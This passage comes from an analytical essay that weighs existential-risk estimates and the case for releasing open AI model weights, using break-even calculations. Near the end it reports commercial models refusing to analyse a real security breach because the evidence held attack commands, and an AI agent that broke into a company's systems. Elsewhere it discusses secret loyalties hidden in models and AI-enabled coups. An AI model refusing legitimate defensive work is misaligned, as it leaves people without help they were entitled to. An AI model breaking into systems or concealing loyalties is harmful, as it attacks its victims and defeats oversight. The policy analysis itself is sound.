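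A forecaster can also use a well-tested model of how the event happens, as with asteroid impacts, the best example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can infer the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how much dust would ruin world agriculture. No comparable model exists for a deliberate pandemic, because the outcome also depends on what attackers want and how governments respond. The 80,000 Hours calculation for stable totalitarianism is structured like a model, but none of its three inputs comes from a tested theory.

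The estimates therefore rest on the forecasters' own judgement. The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave answers close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the written explanations and concluded that the participants were mostly speculating, much as anyone else might.

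They add that policymakers who use any of these numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that specialists forecast less well. The later check of the tournament weakens this advice, because specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and specialists did better on the AI questions.

Their objection to using such numbers in policy is harder to answer, and it applies more clearly to dystopia than to pandemics. A minister who cited 80,000 Hours' 0.3% estimate for stable totalitarianism could explain that it is the product of 25%, 25% and 5%, but not why 80,000 Hours chose those inputs.

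### Vague definitions and the burden of proof

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the field's definitions are too vague for anyone to repeat an assessment and get the same result. For example, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential doesn't specify how much potential must be lost or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. They also say that nobody can tell how accurate Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for total existential risk is, although expressing it as a number makes it look scientific. The media have repeatedly misreported it as the chance of extinction.

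This criticism weakens estimates of dystopia more than estimates of extinction, because people have to share some values to agree on which societies are terrible, but not to agree on whether anyone is alive. Cremer and Kemp observe that under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Many people would be glad to live in that world. Two forecasters could agree about what will happen and still give different probabilities because only one of them counts that world as a catastrophe.

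Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what could kill people separately from which futures are worth having, and to involve a much wider public in the second question. These changes would make estimates of extinction clearer. Researchers could also identify a few outcomes that almost everyone would want to avoid, and forecasters could then estimate how likely those are, though this wouldn't produce a probability of dystopia.

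The philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote *Exaggerating the risks*, demands a solid argument for high figures because he starts from the view that such catastrophes are extremely unlikely. That starting point strongly affects the final estimate. Suppose one person starts at one in a million and another at 1%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The first moves to about one in 100,000 and the second to about 9%. Both have responded equally well to the evidence, but their estimates are still about 9,000 times apart. Beard and colleagues note that starting points matter more than usual for existential risk because there is so little evidence to correct them.

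Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on those who give high estimates, because these estimates are used to justify restrictions. They decline to discuss why forecasts might be too low. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

### Can anyone do without probabilities?

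People have to make choices even when the evidence is poor, and each choice implies a view about probability. A government that won't spend $1 billion to eliminate the risk of a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, assuming it cares only about money. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, applies this point to them. Their claim that restrictions would increase the risk raises the question of how large the increase would be.

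The reply also argues that numbers are clearer than words. A former intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "highly unlikely", and their answers varied widely. The reply's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Two weeks before the invasion, Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance at 34% in mid-December and 45% in late January, and they raised it to 70% two days after the article. The example reflects well on forecasting, but that question was answered within weeks, and forecasts of extinction cannot be checked that quickly.

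Numerical estimates also let readers spot inconsistencies that they couldn't spot if the estimates were given as "negligible", "small" and "unlikely". The reply unintentionally provides an example. It describes someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, would raise this to one in a thousand after a certain major cyberattack, and gives that attack a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the total risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure.

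Ord claims only that his figures show the right order of magnitude. Even that is in doubt for engineered pandemics, since some estimates of extinction are hundreds or thousands of times lower than his figure. Comparisons within each source are more reliable. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is about 300 times his figure for natural ones. In the 2008 survey the ratio for extinction is 40, and in Pamlin and Armstrong's report synthetic biology is 100 times as likely as an ordinary pandemic to end civilisation. The three sources aren't independent, but someone dividing a budget between natural and engineered threats would reach the same general conclusion from any of them.

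Groups may also forecast better than individuals. On the tournament's short-range questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's errors partly cancelled out. This supports using a panel rather than one person's guess to forecast next year's epidemics. A panel might also improve estimates of extinction or dystopia, but the result doesn't justify expecting that, because participants may share the same bias on those questions.

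### Is the evidence weaker for pandemics or for dystopia?

The evidence behind the dystopia estimates is weaker, mainly because few new facts could change them. Pandemic forecasters, by contrast, can learn from every epidemic, and researchers can test parts of the path to an engineered one. When the novice trial showed less benefit from AI than expected, the panel's estimate for a large human-caused epidemic fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small, but it was based on a test result, and a later trial could raise the estimate again.

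No study has done the same for permanent dystopia. Caplan's 5% dates from 2008 and the 80,000 Hours estimate from 2024, and neither came from a panel that could repeat the exercise after each advance in AI. Davidson's estimate for an American coup is somewhat easier to check, because observers can compare some of his assumptions with future laws, elections and military purchases. But no one can observe in time whether a new regime would last forever.

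Pandemic estimates lose most of their advantage over dystopia estimates for the most extreme outcomes. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths resembles many past events, but a pandemic that leaves fewer than 5,000 survivors is as unprecedented as a permanent world dictatorship. Such a pandemic is still easier to define, and biology and epidemiology set some limits on what a disease can do.

The dystopia estimates agree more closely than the pandemic estimates, but this doesn't show that they are more reliable. Caplan's estimate, converted to a probability per century, is less than twice that of 80,000 Hours, while estimates of extinction by an engineered pandemic differ by a factor of thousands. The two dystopia estimates are close partly because so few people have made one. Even the earlier and later 80,000 Hours figures differ roughly a hundredfold. If dozens of forecasters estimated the risk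 of dystopia, their answers might well vary as much as those for pandemics.

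## What do the numbers imply for releasing model weights?

The published estimates aren't enough to decide whether developers should release the weights of strong AI models. The decision depends on how much a release would change each risk, and the figures for coups and dystopia cover only the total risk. But suppose the safeguards' effect in the 2025 forecasting study came entirely from keeping weights closed. A supporter of release would then have to believe that an AI-enabled coup in the United States would be about 2.5 times as bad as a large epidemic, even if release prevented every such coup.

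### The break-even rule

On these two dangers alone, release is the better choice when:

fall in dystopia risk × badness of dystopia > rise in pandemic risk × badness of pandemic

Rearranging gives the condition in a more convenient form:

badness of dystopia ÷ badness of pandemic > rise in pandemic risk ÷ fall in dystopia risk

If a release raised pandemic risk by 1 percentage point and lowered dystopia risk by 0.1 points, it would reduce expected harm only if dystopia were more than ten times as bad as the pandemic. That ratio depends on moral views and on how long each disaster would last, so this section leaves it as a variable.

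The rule assumes that release lowers dystopia risk. If release raises both risks, no ratio can justify it on these grounds. The rule also leaves out cyberattacks, scientific benefits, cheaper software and other factors that would matter in a real decision.

### A worked example

For the pandemic side, the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. Over 30 years at constant risk, these become about 31% and 11%, a gap of 20 points. For the political side, Davidson's estimates for the United States are 10% with AI and 2% without, so AI adds about 8 points. Setting the 20 against the 8 takes several assumptions:

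- AI can already coach half of non-experts through making influenza virus, and the annual risks stay the same for 30 years.
- Closed weights account for the whole gap between 1.25% and 0.4%.
- The choice is between a world where all the strongest models are open and one where all are closed.
- Release can remove some or all of the 8 points that AI adds, but none of the 2 points that Davidson expects without AI.
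- The experts' medians and Davidson's guess are correct.

If a coup and an epidemic were equally bad, releasing the weights would have to cut coup risk by 20 percentage points to break even. By Davidson's figures, AI adds only 8 points, so release would do more harm than good. The table shows how much worse the political disaster has to be for release to break even. The last column replaces Davidson's 8 points with the 80,000 Hours estimate for stable totalitarianism, 0.3% over a century or about 0.09% over 30 years, with all of that risk attributed to AI.

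| Share of the AI-related political risk that release removes | Break-even ratio for a US coup (Davidson) | Break-even ratio for stable totalitarianism (80,000 Hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 220 |
| 50% | 5 | 450 |
| 25% | 10 | 890 |
| 10% | 25 | 2,200 |

For someone who thinks a coup is ten times as bad as a large epidemic, release would therefore have to remove a quarter of the coup risk that AI adds to be justified. The ratios in the last column are much higher, but stable totalitarianism is also much worse than a coup, since it would never end and a coup might fail within two years. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future could easily accept a ratio of 2,200, but someone who cares mostly about people alive today might not.

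The threshold for an epidemic in this comparison is 100,000 deaths, but Righetti's figures for AI-assisted attacks imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Epidemics can also recur, so counting the expected number of epidemics, instead of the chance of at least one, raises every ratio in the table by about a quarter.

### Why 20 points is an upper limit

Closed weights were only one of the study's safeguards. If none of the others does harm, closed weights account for at most 20 points of risk reduction, and they may account for much less. If their share is a quarter, they reduce the risk by 5 points.

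The 20 points are conditional on AI letting half of non-experts make influenza virus. Someone who gives that a 20% chance, and ignores the risk from less capable AI, would cut the 5 points further, to 1. Even if a coup were no worse than an epidemic, release would then break even by removing an eighth of AI's contribution to coup risk. But the 20-point limit holds only for the level of ability that the experts imagined, and more capable AI could push the gap above it.

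No single country could achieve the full reduction either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to DeepSeek R1, a strong open-weight model that a Chinese company produced in January 2025 despite American export controls, and concludes that restricting access alone may make risks harder to see without reducing them in proportion. A single developer's decision has less effect on either risk. If models of similar ability are already open, one more adds little to what an attacker can do or to what restrains a would-be monopolist.

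### Two permanent disasters

The last column of the table compares a permanent disaster with a temporary one. Comparing two permanent disasters also requires an assumption about how open weights would affect the risk of extinction. Suppose that open weights roughly triple that risk, in line with the increase from 0.4% to 1.25% for large epidemics, and that the 2022 tournament's forecasts apply to a world with closed weights.

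The tournament's biological specialists' estimate of extinction risk comes to about 0.4% over 30 years. Open weights would add about 0.8 percentage points, nine times the entire 0.09% risk of stable totalitarianism. The superforecasters' estimate comes to about 0.004%, so open weights would add about 0.008 points. On that estimate, release would break even if it removed 9% of the totalitarian risk, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. The hundredfold difference between the two groups' extinction estimates is enough to reverse the decision about release.

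### Does release make a seizure of power less likely?

The share in the table's first column matters as much as any other number in the calculation, but a search of research papers and news coverage found no estimate of it. The search also found no probability of a coup or dystopia conditional on whether weights are open, so all the evidence is indirect.

Of the published estimates, Caplan's conditional ones bear most closely on releasing model weights. He considers permanent world totalitarianism 250 times as likely if the number of countries falls to one as if it does not fall. This is weak support for thinking that a world with many independent holders of strong AI would be much safer than a world with one. Caplan's argument relies on countries having armies that can resist a conqueror and prosperous citizens whom people elsewhere can envy, and a group gets neither by downloading a model.

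The analogy fits better for a government that can't build a strong model and would otherwise rent one from abroad. Hrant Kostanyan makes the case for such governments in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), reporting that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of AI through paid connections. That figure measures market share rather than political power. Kostanyan also works for the AI company Reflection, so he may have a commercial interest in the argument.

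When the host of an interview carried by The Cognitive Revolution asked what might warn of a coup, Davidson first named the gap in ability between the top AI companies, then the gap between those companies and open-source models. He added that he didn't have "an amazing answer". According to the 2025 report by Davidson and colleagues, such gaps matter because the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI, and because exclusive access also makes the other routes to a coup easier. For example, a head of state could use superior AI advice to get loyal systems into the army, and a chief executive could use it to hide secret loyalties from inspectors.

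By this measure, open models have helped so far. Semafor reports that the British government's AI testing institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Nobody can take published models away from the public, but if developers stopped publishing weights, the best of these models would fall further behind the closed ones every month.

Open weights might also expose a secret loyalty, because outside researchers can examine the model. But Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the training data and code too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers of open-weight models publish neither.

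### What publishing weights leaves unchanged

Computing power would stay concentrated even if model weights were released. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) predicts that open models will increase competition among companies that build on them, but not among the few that supply computing power and specialised chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, far more than a dissident or a small hospital has.

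This matters more as AI becomes able to replace staff. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that matches human experts. A newspaper with the same weights might run ten. Releasing the weights would give both the same quality of advice, but the company could get far more work done.

A plotter inside an AI company would also have access to unreleased models. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and warns that access to the best models could become very limited. An open model four months behind is a useful counterweight if progress is steady, but much less useful if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

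Authoritarian governments can download open models too. 80,000 Hours says that a regime could buy, copy or steal the technology that makes its rule permanent instead of inventing it. Published weights can be copied for free. The largest autocracies would gain little from this, since they can build their own models, but for a smaller one, open weights might be the only way to get a strong model that no foreign supplier can switch off.

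Gladstein replies in the Journal of Democracy that these governments are using AI for surveillance and censorship anyway, so activists need it to fight back. The Human Rights Foundation has equipped dozens of activists with AI assistants, who have built apps for prisoners' families and tools for communicating when the internet goes down. This is good evidence that AI helps dissidents organise, but not that it helps them more than it helps the police.

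China's government evidently thinks it can allow open models without losing control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster thinks China hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. Still, a government so alert to political threats would probably have restricted open weights by now if it saw them as a serious danger to its rule.

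The two sides of the break-even rule also affect each other. Caplan worries that fear of pandemics and other catastrophes could lead governments to adopt widespread surveillance, which a totalitarian movement might later take over. If attackers used an open model to start an epidemic, the risk of dystopia could therefore rise too. A serious effort to keep all weights closed could also raise that risk, because it would need international monitoring and enforcement, and 80,000 Hours warns that totalitarians could capture institutions of that kind.

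Release probably lowers the risk of a coup by people with exclusive access, but it is hard to see how it could remove most of the risk that AI adds. For example, it would not stop a president from ordering a robot army that obeys only him. Claims that release removes 10% or 25% of the added risk seem easier to defend than claims of 50% or 100%, though this is a judgement about the arguments, and no one has measured the share.

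### Marginal risk in official and academic assessments

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk, the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk in the creation of fake sexual images of real people.

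How much misuse an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. A strong model of any kind may enable much more misuse than a web search, but an open model enables more than a closed one only where the closed model's safeguards would have stopped the misuse. Those safeguards don't stop everything. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with the help of AI, mostly closed models.

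Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and leaves out the downsides of keeping a model closed. They list the spread of decision-making power among the benefits of open models but don't put a number on it. At present, the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, whereas anyone can change an open one.

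The American government reached a similar position that year. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommended monitoring and left open the option of restricting some models later. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" and preferred to gather more evidence.

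The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes assessing marginal risk as complex in practice. It has a chapter on biological and chemical risks but none on the concentration of power, although Davidson helped write it. Officials who rely on it will find far more about the biological side of the break-even rule than about the concentration of power.

It also warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. Suppose the annual risk of a large epidemic is 0.3%, and each of ten successive releases raises it by a tenth of its level at the time. The risk would reach almost 0.8%, yet reviewers who compare each model only with the one before might approve all ten. The benefits could also build up unnoticed if each release makes a monopoly slightly harder to achieve.

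### A model of who gains from release

Commey's paper comes closest to a formal version of the break-even rule. It assumes that if a developer withholds a model, other groups will eventually get something equivalent by theft, their own research or a foreign release. Each group has a rate λ, and the chance that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). If q is how useful the model is to the group, release adds this much to its expected capability at that time:

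q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates for getting a comparable model without release are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, adversaries gain 39% of its usefulness from release after one year, and defenders gain 50%. An amateur with no other way to get such a model gains almost 100%. The 2025 forecasting study was about amateurs of this kind, so faster access for defenders does not by itself make release safe.

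Commey compares four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and nearly unrestricted immediate release. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and nearly unrestricted release in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Narrowing the ranges of the assumptions lowered the share for permanent control to 8%, and widening them raised it to 32%.

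Commey's model includes the danger that someone captures a closed provider for political ends only as part of a single cost, which also covers provider security failures and other problems. The main example sets this cost to zero, but the original 2,048 combinations vary it. In those combinations, permanent control came out best in 26% of cases when the cost was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 13% when it was in the highest quarter. An estimate of the political danger could therefore change which policy looks best.

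### Delay, partial release and shared access

A developer can delay release while defenders prepare. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, whereas Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its announcement. Delay helps only if defenders have a working defence before a sophisticated adversary gets an equivalent model. With Commey's illustrative rates, defenders take about five months on average, and a one-year head start gives them a 70% chance of finishing in time. If they took four years on average, as they might with a new vaccine, the chance would be about 15%.

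Delaying release also has a political drawback, because it lets a small group keep sole control of the model for longer. Davidson expects the danger of AI-enabled coups to emerge and be settled within about four years. In Commey's main example, the best head start for defenders is 1.7 years, which could cover much of that period.

Developers could also make the published model less dangerous. Researchers are trying to remove knowledge of biological threats from models in a way that later training can't undo. Success would lower pandemic risk while keeping almost all the political benefits of release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that robust removal has been hard so far.

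*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, proposes tiers of openness based on how safe a model has proved to be. There is some agreement about the lowest-risk tier. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the companies most worried about the strongest open models, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good in *Our position on open-weights models*. If a model adds nothing to pandemic risk, even a tiny reduction in dystopia risk justifies releasing it.

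Davidson and colleagues favour a different compromise, in which developers share their strongest systems with several independent bodies. In the interview, Davidson suggested sharing them with political parties and different parts of government. Davidson and colleagues also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, and governments to avoid a single central AI project unless one is needed to reduce other risks.

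Shared access weakens the case for release, because the alternative to release is then better than a monopoly. Suppose that release would remove 4 of Davidson's 8 points and that shared access would remove 3 with no increase in epidemic risk. Release then removes only 1 point more than shared access but adds 20 points of epidemic risk, so the break-even ratio rises from 5 to 20.

But whoever grants access can also withdraw it. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could dismantle many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. Users can also be left without help when a provider means well. After an AI agent broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attack because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. An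 opposition party or a court with a copy of the weights would be similarly protected against being cut off, if it also had the computing power to run them.
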